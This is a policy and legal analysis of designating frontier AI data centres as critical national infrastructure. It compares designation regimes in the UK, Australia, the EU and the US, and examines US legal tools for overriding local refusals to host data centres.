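# Treating frontier AI compute as critical national infrastructure: legal powers, precedents and consequences

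## What frontier compute is and what "critical national infrastructure" means

Frontier compute is the chips, buildings and power supply that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Most of the known sites are very large data centres in the United States, and the frontier labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others) depend on them. Governments have begun to treat these sites as strategic assets, in some cases under the label "critical national infrastructure" (CNI). The equivalent term in American law is "critical infrastructure". Meanwhile, many towns and counties have refused to host the sites. How far the label can settle that conflict depends on what the sites are, who owns each part, and what a government intends when it applies the label.

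### Inside a frontier data centre

An AI data centre is a group of large halls full of computer racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 AI chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers outside release it. Substations, emergency diesel generators and often a gas-fired power plant surround the halls.

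The chillers also affect security, because they are so large that analysts find the sites on satellite pictures. A government could hardly keep such a site secret. Vetting the workforce is also hard, since thousands of people from many firms pass through a big site during construction.

The industry measures sites by electrical power, and two different numbers circulate. IT power is what the computing hardware can draw. Total facility power adds cooling and other overhead; in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* the default is to multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for the rest. A "1.2-gigawatt campus" in a press release and an 824-megawatt entry in a table can be the same place. (A gigawatt, GW, is 1,000 megawatts, MW, and is roughly the average consumption of Seattle.)

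Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total power. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. The largest site in its directory is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026 put Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW, behind a campus where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic. These rankings change quickly, and by Epoch AI's count the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI leased the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026. At 10 GW, it is several times the size of any site now running.

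Epoch AI's model estimates that a typical site with 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the owner replaces the chips after three years and falls to about $7 billion if the owner replaces them after seven. Chips and servers are by far the largest expense, so much of what a government would be protecting is equipment that its owner expects to scrap within a few years. Dams and reactors, the usual comparisons, are built to last much longer.

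### Who owns what: the example of Abilene

The campus at Abilene, in west Texas, belongs to Stargate, the $500 billion building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that, as of November 2026, the campus has 824 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $31.2 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first of eight buildings was running sixteen months later. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. Epoch AI infers from the pace of the earlier buildings that the last two began running around 1 November.

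Different companies own different parts of the campus. Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, and leases land to the developer, Crusoe, which puts up the buildings, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, an entry in an industry directory. Crusoe funded the project through a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Nvidia supplies the chips. Oracle, the cloud company, owns them and provides computing as a service, which OpenAI, the lab, uses for its models. AEP Texas, the utility, connects the campus to the grid that ERCOT operates for most of the state.

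SpaceXAI owns the older Colossus 1, but a competitor, Anthropic, uses it. Tenants also change their plans. OpenAI had planned to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved the extra capacity to other locations, and Microsoft then took a 900 MW site next door (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026).

Different legal powers apply to different parties in this chain. A zoning refusal would stop Crusoe from building. A security rule for data-centre operators would bind Crusoe or Oracle, depending on how the drafters defined "operator". A government that wanted to influence which models run on the chips would have to deal with Oracle's contract, or with OpenAI.

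More parties are involved when a data centre's operator or users are abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, surveyed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. The second figure is uncertain, because investment is only a proxy for computing capacity and more than half the projects had no identifiable operator. Regardless of the exact share, the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim jurisdiction over the same machines. Whether any claim leads to control depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, makes a similar distinction from an engineering perspective, between legal sovereignty and the practical ability to see what a system is doing and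 act on it. A state can give itself legal sovereignty by statute, but practical control takes staff, access and technical knowledge, which the companies mostly hold.

### Three things a government may mean by CNI

Critical infrastructure has no commonly accepted definition, according to CIPedia's *Critical Infrastructure*, a reference site for specialists, but the official definitions have a common core. A 2001 American act defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, a later briefing for Congress, still lists defining and identifying such assets among its enduring concerns. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats, includes essential workers as well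 as facilities and networks, according to Slaughter and May's *Designating UK data centres as critical national infrastructure*. The European Union's definition covers anything "necessary for the provision of an essential service", which looks like a lower bar.

All of these tests depend on what would happen if the country lost the infrastructure. They don't cover whether the country needs more of it or who should be allowed to use it. Officials nevertheless use the term for all three issues, and designation, which formally gives a sector, company or site CNI status, may be used to address any of them.

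The state **protects** a site against sabotage, hacking and blackouts through security standards, background checks, incident reports and threat briefings. Britain's designation of data centres in 2024 mainly offered this kind of protection, though industry representatives saw it more as a statement of intent, according to The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its 'Critical National Infrastructure'*.

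**Promoting** a site means helping it get built. The state may offer quicker permits, public land, loans or tax relief. It may also use an override, which is any lawful way for a higher authority to let a project go ahead where a local authority has refused or would refuse it.

Under **command**, the state decides how a site operates: whose orders come first, which customers it must serve or drop, and whether it may shut down. The best-known American instrument, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other business. Its definition of critical infrastructure, as given in USLegal's *Critical Infrastructure Law and Legal Definition*, is close to the one in the 2001 act. Because a law about guarding assets and a law about directing industry define the term in nearly the same way, a listener cannot tell which one an official has in mind when using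 it.

Electricity regulation shows that governments can protect infrastructure, or command its owners, without promoting its construction. American grid companies must meet federal security standards, including physical protection for their most important substations. Meeting those standards does not give a utility the right to build a new power line, because that permission comes mostly from the states, which can refuse it. In May 2025, about a week before Consumers Energy was due to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, the US Department of Energy ordered that the plant stay available. The order did not give anyone permission to build anything.

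Governments could control data centres in much more detail than power plants. A power plant makes one interchangeable product, so a government can order it to do little more than keep running. Chips can run any model for any customer, so an order could also specify which models they run and for whom.

### Who normally decides whether a site goes up

A data centre developer in the United States ordinarily needs consents from several separate bodies, and no national official approves or rejects the data centre as such. Local government usually controls land use through zoning rules, which set what kinds of building are allowed where. If the site is already zoned for data centres, the developer may need little more than building permits. Otherwise, an elected council or board typically holds a hearing and votes. The British equivalent is planning permission from the local council, though ministers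 can decide some large cases themselves.

State agencies issue most environmental permits, applying both federal and state law. The Clean Air Act, for example, imposes major permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale generators could reach such limits within hours, which helps explain why operators reserve diesel for backup.

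The grid connection can be the slowest of these. The utility and the grid operator have to work out whether the lines can carry the load, and who pays for new ones if they cannot. Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a presentation to the Texas utility regulator, reported that new requests to connect large loads were outpacing approvals by more than 1,300%. Lancium was lobbying for new transmission lines at the time, and it called power for AI a matter of economic leadership and "national security", so developers were already using this framing. Its own Abilene site had approval for 1,200 MW. Epoch AI found that at least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants to get around the connection queue.

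Abilene needed no override. The city annexed more than 800 acres for the campus in 2021, and that December the city and Taylor County approved tax abatements. The mayor and the county judge, the county's chief elected official, praised the later expansion in an announcement by Crusoe (2025). About 3,000 people were working on the site in July 2025, but Lancium planned for only about 30 technical staff for each finished building. By contrast, Lordstown, Ohio, where another Stargate site stands, has banned future data centres.

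A temporary ban of this sort is called a moratorium. The local authority stops approving or allowing construction of a type of project for a set period, often while it writes new rules. Many American localities have adopted one since 2025. Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government overrides state or local law, so a state legislature could cancel a county's moratorium, and Congress, within its constitutional powers, could cancel a state's. Eminent domain, called compulsory purchase in Britain, is the power to take private property for public use with compensation. It can be used when an owner refuses to sell, but does not by itself force a council to rezone the land.

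Each of these tools deals with one consent at a time. If a state preempts a zoning refusal, the developer still has to secure electricity, and a project offered federal land may still have to wait for a state air permit. Claims that a government can simply "designate" a data centre into existence usually omit these remaining requirements.

### What is at stake if compute becomes a security matter

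A national-security framing means governing frontier compute mainly as a question of protecting the state from adversaries. If a government uses this framing to justify building despite local refusal, oversight, the independence of the labs and legitimacy all become uncertain. Somebody has to inspect the sites and the models on them, and check the government's own use, which is harder when the details are secret. A company that owes its land, power or permits to the state may find it difficult to turn down a military contract or criticise policy in public. Legitimacy is the degree to which people accept that those entitled to decide did so, and did so fairly. Those people include both residents near the sites and people far away who will be affected by what the models do.

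Protection affects oversight most directly, because it brings secrecy. Promotion strains legitimacy, and command is the main threat to a lab's independence. These pairings are approximate, since a lab can also lose its independence through favours, without ever receiving an order.

The evidence is patchy. Statutes and rulings establish what officials may do, but legislators wrote many of the relevant powers long before frontier data centres existed, and a power can go unused for decades. Evidence about outcomes comes mainly from past disputes over dams, reactors and telephone networks, which have been settled but involved very different technology. Most current disputes over data centres are too recent to have run their course, and much of the record comes from companies and officials with a stake in the result. Polls measure opinion about data centres at one moment and in one wording, which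 differs from consent to a particular site. Local votes, where they were held, are a closer measure of consent. Theories of security politics offer reasons to expect power to move towards the executive and its contractors, but they don't estimate how much.

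## What designation laws do

The legal effect of designation varies. It can be a status that a minister announces without any statute behind it, or it can bring a company under an act with reporting deadlines, fines and emergency powers. The British, Australian, European and American regimes differ in the effect they give designation and in whether their definitions cover a very large AI training site.

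### Britain: a status first, duties later

On 12 September 2024 the British government announced that data centres would count as critical national infrastructure, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The designation is government policy and has no basis in an act of Parliament. Operators got a dedicated team of officials to monitor threats, priority help from agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordination with the emergency services during an incident. The designation did not impose new duties on operators or give ministers new powers over them.

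The designation did not change who decides planning applications. In the same announcement, the government welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, whose developer had applied to Hertsmere Borough Council for permission. The council approved the application in January 2025. Ministers can decide such cases themselves, but that power comes from planning law and predates the designation.

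The duties come in a separate measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it covers data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 1 MW if the site serves other organisations, or at least 10 MW if a company runs it only for itself. Any site that could train a frontier model, such as the Stargate campus at Abilene, is far above both thresholds. Operators would have to take appropriate security measures, report a significant incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them, and the heaviest ordinary fines would reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

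The bill would also let a minister direct a regulated company to do something, or to stop doing it, where a threat to its systems endangers national security. None of this binds an operator until the bill becomes law and ministers bring the relevant parts into force.

### Australia: the power to step in

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 originally covered ports, electricity, gas and water. Amendments in 2021 widened it to 11 sectors, including data storage or processing. Companies responsible for critical assets must tell the government who owns and controls them, and keep a written programme for managing risks. They must also report cyber incidents, within 12 hours for those that significantly disrupt an essential service and within 72 hours for lesser ones.

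In the data sector, the definition depends on who the customers are. The operator must knowingly either supply its service to a government body or handle business-critical data for another critical infrastructure operator. A small cloud facility that serves hospitals could therefore qualify, while a gigawatt campus that only trained one lab's models might not. The home affairs minister can bring such a campus under the law by declaring that individual asset critical, and can do so privately if publicity would create a risk.

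Australia's emergency powers are the strongest in any of the four regimes. They apply when an incident affects a critical asset, there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security, and no other regulatory system offers an effective response. The minister may then authorise officials to demand information from the company, or to order it to take specific action if it is unwilling or unable to deal with the problem. As a last resort, and only for cyber incidents, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, may work on the company's systems itself. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree to this. Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

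The law limits these powers to incidents, so a minister could not use them merely because they disliked a lab's choice of customers. An older power in the same act is looser. It lets the minister direct an operator to remove a security risk, but only after the domestic intelligence service has issued an adverse assessment. Designation also affects investors, because a foreign buyer generally needs the treasurer's approval before taking a direct stake in a business that the act covers.

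### The European Union: one directive hands over to another

NIS2, a cybersecurity directive the EU adopted in December 2022, lists data centre and cloud providers under "digital infrastructure" and generally applies to those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage risks to their systems, including physical ones, and report significant incidents with a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Regulators can also give binding instructions and, if a company persistently fails to comply, seek a temporary ban on its chief executive acting as a manager. Regulators can use these powers to enforce security duties, but not to choose whose computing work a provider runs.

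As in Australia, the definition leaves a gap, because the preamble to NIS2 excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. If a lab rents computing from a cloud company, the directive covers the site's operator. But a lab that built a site for its own use could fall outside the definition unless it also sold cloud services.

The second directive, on the resilience of critical entities, requires member states to identify critical companies in 11 sectors, including digital infrastructure, by July 2026. This resembles CNI designation more closely than NIS2 does, but the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties because NIS2 already covers the sector. The main effect of being on the national list is that a data centre company falls into NIS2's stricter category whatever its size.

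### The United States: sixteen sectors and a coordinating agency

The 2001 American definition does not itself give any company a status. Presidents sort infrastructure into sectors by memorandum, and the current one, NSM-22 of April 2024, lists 16, including energy, dams, communications and information technology. Each sector has a lead agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads eight of them and coordinates the work across all 16. CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council Charter* (2024) sets up a "consensus-based" body for the agencies that share this work.

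In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, described critical infrastructure status as a special category for things the population and economy depend on. The benefits for companies are mostly services. The article lists help with continuity and incident response, security software, access to federal monitoring systems and tailored threat intelligence, which are often free.

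The main general duty is not yet final. A 2022 law, known as CIRCIA, requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, then delayed the final version until at least May 2026. According to a law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), much of the dispute was over which companies the rule should cover. Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Publishes CIRCIA Meeting Schedule* (2026) shows that CISA was still arranging public meetings for June 2026. A company could therefore belong to a designated sector for years without owing this duty.

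The United States does not designate data centres as a critical infrastructure sector of their own. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), a think-tank report, argues that no federal agency is therefore responsible for studying new risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack on them. That may overstate the gap, because the information technology and communications sectors already cover related businesses, and Hayden thinks one of them could cover frontier models. Still, no one in the federal government seems to be responsible for frontier compute specifically.

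### ANCHOR-CI

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security set up a framework for working with companies, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Hayden told CyberScoop that it gives CISA's director the authority to add individual companies to existing sectors. If adding a company meant designating it, the director could bring OpenAI or Oracle into the regime by their own decision.

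The power looks narrower than that. ANCHOR-CI is an advisory body whose councils send recommendations to the homeland security secretary through the director, according to the summary in Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). A former CISA employee explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that each of the 16 sectors has a council of companies, and that the director now approves or removes its members directly. The director can therefore give a lab a seat on a sector's council, which brings contact with officials and perhaps earlier warning of threats. The seat does not include a building permit, and neither account mentions a security duty attached to it.

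ANCHOR-CI replaces a framework that ran for 20 years until Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, ended it in March 2025. The sector councils then lost the legal protection that let them jointly advise the government in private. ANCHOR-CI restores that protection by exempting them from the usual rules on public notice and public records for advisory committees, although freedom-of-information law still applies. It also adds councils for issues that cross sectors, for particular industries and for regions, so a council on AI threats could meet without a new sector. Smart Cities Dive, quoting the department's filing, reports that the forums include law enforcement and intelligence officials as well as cybersecurity officials.

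The arrangement lasts two years unless the secretary extends it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. It would give a lab access quickly, but with no guarantee of keeping it. A director who can remove members has some leverage over a company that values its access, and a lab in dispute with the administration would have to consider that.

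### The proposal for an AI sector

*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to create a critical infrastructure sector for AI by memorandum. Frontier compute would be only one part of the sector, which would cover the labs and their models, the data centres, the specialised chip industry and the platforms that deliver AI to users. It would also include outside infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as a power plant on a data centre campus.

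The argument follows a four-part test that CISA drew up after Congress asked in 2021 for a way to assess new sectors:

- The candidate must be a coherent group of assets with common functions.
- Its disruption must be debilitating for the country.
- Existing rules must fail to manage its risks.
- It must stand to gain from the coordination that designation brings.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third conditions, which concern disruption and existing rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that many services run on models from a handful of companies, so one compromised model could spread faults to everything built on it. They also argue that no existing authority covers risks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data or the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

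Space systems are an awkward precedent for this argument because they were also a candidate, and the president left them out of NSM-22 in 2024. Senior officials said then that space was so much a part of "many different sectors" that a separate one made no sense. The same could be said of AI, and the proposal's own evidence strengthens the comparison by citing uses in drug reviews, bank fraud detection, grid maintenance and military planning. Americans for Responsible Innovation reply that space already had regulators with authority over its core functions, whereas AI does not. That reply addresses the point about existing rules, but not AI's overlap with other sectors.

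Several of the weak points the proposal identifies are outside the data centres: lightly guarded substations, large transformers that can take months or years to replace, and the few exchange points that carry much of the internet's traffic. These belong to the energy and communications sectors, which already have critical infrastructure status and are still vulnerable. Designating the data centres as well might prompt someone to map how they depend on these sectors, but it would not by itself improve security at substations.

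#### The attacks cited in its favour

The proposal's main example of a physical threat is Iran's attack on Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Iranian state media called the targets "the enemy's technological infrastructure". CyberScoop reports that drones carried out the attack. It also cites Ukrainian drone strikes on Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, and reports that the strikes disrupted critical internet services. Neither account gives the cost, the length of any outage or the number of machines destroyed.

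The strikes show that a state at war will treat a commercial data centre as a target. They are weaker evidence of a threat to the American AI sector. The Amazon sites were in another country, where the Emirates and their allies were responsible for air defence, and Wildberries is a retailer. Neither case involved a known frontier training site in the United States, where an attacker would face very different defences.

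#### The replies

Both former officials CyberScoop interviewed expect some form of designation. Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over the lead role, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in AI policy, and said that the attempt to create a space sector had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner". Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, warned against simply adding a seventeenth sector when the existing 16 are "all over the place" in how they function.

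CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had taken a different approach before the proposal appeared. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he describes AI as derived from critical infrastructure, while the things that make it work, including data centres, are "probably critical". He wants the agency to focus on the particular systems whose loss would do the most harm rather than on whole sectors. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reports that he had also played down formal lead-agency titles. His approach seems better suited to frontier compute because it could single out a few dozen very large sites without covering every company that sells AI software. But it would also weaken the proposal's main aim, a lead agency with clear responsibility.

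CISA's ability to do the job at present is also doubtful. Jessica Maksimov, one of the proposal's writers, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense as lead because it already works across departments. In May, however, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had undergone deep staff cuts and had never replaced its chief AI officer. CISA also did not get early access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking ability, though other agencies did. According to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026), the agency's plan mentions AI only briefly.

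The sharpest criticism came from outside government, in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026). It cites unnamed sources who say that designation would mainly increase surveillance of the industry's critics, by letting companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about citizens. The recommendations in *The Invisible Backbone* cover foreign states, supply chains and security standards, and do not mention protesters. Still, a channel for sharing threat information can be used to report on demonstrators as easily as on hackers unless its rules forbid it, and the proposal does not suggest such a rule.

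On 20 November, Boguslaw still described the designation as something industry groups were pushing for. Less than a week later, the White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which presents a programme that includes modernising federal systems. Such a programme may eventually lead to a new sector, but that is different from revising the list of sectors.

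### The critical-technologies list

In the same month as the proposal, the White House seemed to move the other way. Its *Critical and Emerging Technologies List* (2024) had included "high-performance data storage and data centers" among the subfields of advanced computing. A new version, in an appendix to its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), dropped the entry. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reports that the list shrank from 18 categories to 14 and also lost cloud services, batteries and gas turbines. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* puts the new total at 15. TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* said in its headline that data centres were no longer "critical" technology.

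The two uses of "critical" have little to do with each other. The technologies list names fields in which the United States wants to lead, and agencies are told to give those fields a dedicated place in their research. Officials also consult the list when they write export controls, screen foreign investment and vet research grants, but only as a guide. Stony Brook University's *Critical & Emerging Technologies* tells its researchers that work on a listed technology is not restricted or export-controlled for that reason alone. Designation as infrastructure, by contrast, is about existing facilities and what would happen if they failed. A dam, for example, can be critical infrastructure because its collapse would be a disaster, even though dams are a mature technology that doesn't need to be on a research list.

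The removal is therefore poor evidence that the government cares less about data centres. AI and autonomy remain on the list, with 12 subfields, and TechRadar notes that data storage and security are still listed under another heading. The strategy also lists the disruption of infrastructure by adversaries as a threat. The change may slightly affect which research an agency funds or which foreign purchases it examines, but it removed no legal protection from data centres.

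### Does designation override local planning?

Nothing in the texts of the four regimes suggests that CNI status would let a data-centre project go ahead over a council's refusal, although many people on both sides of data-centre disputes assume it would (see the "promote" column of the table).

| Regime | Protect | Promote | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 designation | Dedicated officials; priority help from security agencies | Reassurance to investors, with no legal effect | None |
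| UK, bill as introduced | Security duties; incident reports in 24 and 72 hours | None | Ministerial directions on national-security grounds |
| Australia, 2018 act as amended | Ownership register; risk programme; incident reports in 12 or 72 hours | None | Directions to operators; intelligence agency may step in during a cyber incident |
| EU, NIS2 and critical-entities directives | Risk management; incident reports in stages | None | Binding instructions, to enforce security duties only |
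| US, existing sectors | Threat intelligence and services; incident reports once the rule is final | None | None from designation itself |
| US, proposed AI sector | Lead agency; security standards; incident reports | Faster permits and financing, through existing powers | Coordinated use of the Defense Production Act |

The Australian act is the most explicit. It provides that state and territory laws continue to operate wherever they can do so alongside it. Land-use planning is largely a matter for the states. A data centre company can comply with both the federal act and a state planning refusal by not building, so the two don't conflict.

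The proposed American sector comes closest to the popular idea, because its lead agency would coordinate powers that could "expedite infrastructure buildouts", such as streamlined permitting. But a presidential memorandum would create the sector, and a president can use a memorandum to tell federal agencies to cooperate and work faster, but not to give them authority over county zoning that Congress has not granted. The White House used a separate executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), to speed up construction, and that order concerns federal permits.

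Designation can still help a developer indirectly. An applicant can cite it as official evidence of national need, and a planning authority or inspector may give that some weight. Restrictions on information about infrastructure may also leave objectors with less evidence to use. These effects depend on how each decision-maker responds, and a council can still refuse permission for a designated site. A legislature could change this by writing a planning rule into the designation statute, for example that listed sites need only national consent. That rule, rather than the designation, would remove the council's power to decide, and the legislature could pass it without designating anything.

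## How US law lets governments override local refusal

American towns and counties get their zoning power from their states, and the Supreme Court has accepted zoning as constitutional since *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* in 1926. The federal government has no general planning power, so federal officials need an act of Congress covering that kind of project to override a local refusal. Congress has passed such acts for gas pipelines, power lines, cell towers and nuclear reactors, but not for data centres.

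Part of the reason is geography. A single county could block a pipeline that has to cross three states, but a data centre has what the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* calls a "discrete footprint", so a developer who fails in one county can try another. People who expect a federal override still reason from the older cases. Scott Segal of the law and lobbying firm Bracewell told Bloomberg Law in 2026 that the country would not go without data centres because they are "too important", and the article cited fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents.

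### What Congress may and may not order

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state and local law. But Congress may not give orders to state and local officials, a rule called the anti-commandeering doctrine. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting.

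The doctrine limits how Congress could word an override. An act that ordered a county board to rezone a field, or told state legislatures not to pass moratoria, would be unconstitutional. An act that gave developers a right to build data centres meeting federal standards would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge, because it would regulate private companies. That right would override any conflicting county ordinance without ordering the county to do anything.

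No court has yet decided whether Congress can regulate where data centres are built. The case for that power, according to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, is that Congress may regulate interstate commerce, lower courts treat the internet as part of that commerce, and data centres perform vital functions in the internet. Davidson (2026) reported that analysts considered the extent of this authority untested and thought it could lead to complicated lawsuits. A challenge to federal siting rules would probably fail, though, because the Supreme Court has let Congress regulate marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, and a gigawatt data centre campus affects interstate commerce far more obviously.

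Congress can also act indirectly. It can impose taxes, and it can attach conditions to federal grants if the conditions are clear, relate to the grant's purpose and leave states a real choice to refuse. It can also require state regulators to consider a policy by a deadline, without requiring them to adopt it.

### Pipelines: eminent domain in private hands

Section 7(h) of the Natural Gas Act, which Congress added in 1947, lets private companies use eminent domain to build interstate pipelines. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies that the public needs a pipeline, the company can go to court to take a right of way from any owner who will not agree on a price. Courts have also held that FERC's approval overrides local zoning rules that would block the pipeline.

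The leading case is *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021). PennEast had a certificate for a 116-mile pipeline from Pennsylvania and wanted to cross more than 40 parcels in which New Jersey held an interest, mostly conservation easements. The state argued that a private company could not sue it without its consent. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for PennEast. The majority reasoned that the states had accepted federal eminent domain when they joined the union, and that the federal government could pass that power on to a company.

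PennEast cancelled the pipeline about three months later. Despite winning its case over the land, the company could not build without a water-quality certificate from New Jersey, which it still lacked. States issue these certificates under the Clean Water Act, and the Natural Gas Act preserves that power.

No federal statute gives data-centre developers a power like section 7(h). They benefit from section 7(h) indirectly when a pipeline company takes land to supply a gas plant on a data-centre campus. State laws let utilities take land for power lines, and Collins (2026), in *70% of Americans don’t want data centers built nearby*, reports that eminent domain is already forcing landowners to sell for infrastructure that serves data centres. A state could also take land for the data halls themselves. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted economic development as a public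 use, though many states then restricted takings for that purpose.

Opponents of data centres can use the same power. *Stealing land in data center fight*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes how Nashville's mayor tried to stop a data centre by filing legislation to condemn the site, which a company had contracted to buy.

### Power lines: a federal backstop

Section 216 of the Federal Power Act, added in 2005, lets FERC approve a new power line in certain cases where a state has not. The Department of Energy must first designate the area as a "national interest" corridor, usually because congestion there is raising costs or threatening supply.

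The 2005 text of section 216 covered states that had "withheld approval for more than 1 year". FERC read this to include states that had denied a permit. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* (2009), a federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a state that promptly denies a permit has not withheld a decision. The ruling meant that a state could block the use of the federal power by denying a permit within a year. Another appeals court threw out the first corridors in 2011, and FERC approved no transmission lines under section 216 in the section's first sixteen years.

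Congress amended Section 216 in the infrastructure act of November 2021, so that FERC may also step in when a state has denied an application. A company with a FERC permit can use eminent domain against private owners if FERC finds that the company made good-faith efforts to deal with them. Unlike a pipeline company after *PennEast*, it cannot take state land. Section 216 does not apply in the area served by the ERCOT grid, which covers most of Texas, including the Abilene campus.

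The history of section 216 shows that a similar rule for data centres would need careful drafting. Congress clearly meant to create a federal override in 2005, but a court later interpreted one phrase in a way that disabled it for twelve years.

### Cell towers: local power with limits

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 leaves decisions about cell towers with local governments but limits why and how they can refuse them. A council may not discriminate unreasonably between competing providers, and its rules may not prohibit mobile service, outright or in effect. It must decide within a reasonable time and put any refusal in writing, supported by substantial evidence in a written record. It may not refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. A company that thinks a council has broken these rules has 30 days to sue.

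Courts enforce even the law's procedural requirements. In *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015), a Georgia city rejected a 108-foot tower disguised as a tree. Its letter gave no reasons, and the city published the detailed minutes of the hearing 26 days later. The Supreme Court held that the city had to give its reasons at essentially the same time as the refusal, because the company could not otherwise decide whether to sue.

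Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) cites the 1996 act as a precedent for a larger federal role in data-centre siting. Extending the act's cell-tower rule to data centres would need a new statute, which would probably invalidate flat bans like the one in Lordstown, Ohio, and limit how long a moratorium could last. A county could still refuse a particular campus over noise or water if it had evidence and gave written reasons. That makes the cell-tower rule the mildest of the federal models, and perhaps the easiest to defend to residents.

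The ban on prohibiting service suits data centres less well than phone towers. Phones need a tower nearby, so a town that refuses every tower leaves its residents without coverage. Those residents could still use AI if the town refused every data centre, because the models can run hundreds of miles away. Congress would need another test for when local refusals had gone too far, such as a statewide shortage of sites.

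### Reactors: federal control of one subject

Congress has taken over some fields so completely that states may not regulate them at all, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. Lawyers call this field preemption. One such field is the radiation safety of nuclear plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates under the Atomic Energy Act.

A 1976 California law stopped new nuclear plants until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of their waste. Utilities argued that this was a safety rule, which only the federal government could make. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the law. It accepted California's economic reason, that plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut and become very expensive for customers, and declined to look for a hidden motive.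 States could still decide whether they needed a plant, what kind and at what cost.

Later courts have not always accepted a state's stated reasons for its laws. In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws aimed at closing a reactor, largely because the legislative record showed that lawmakers were worried about radiation.

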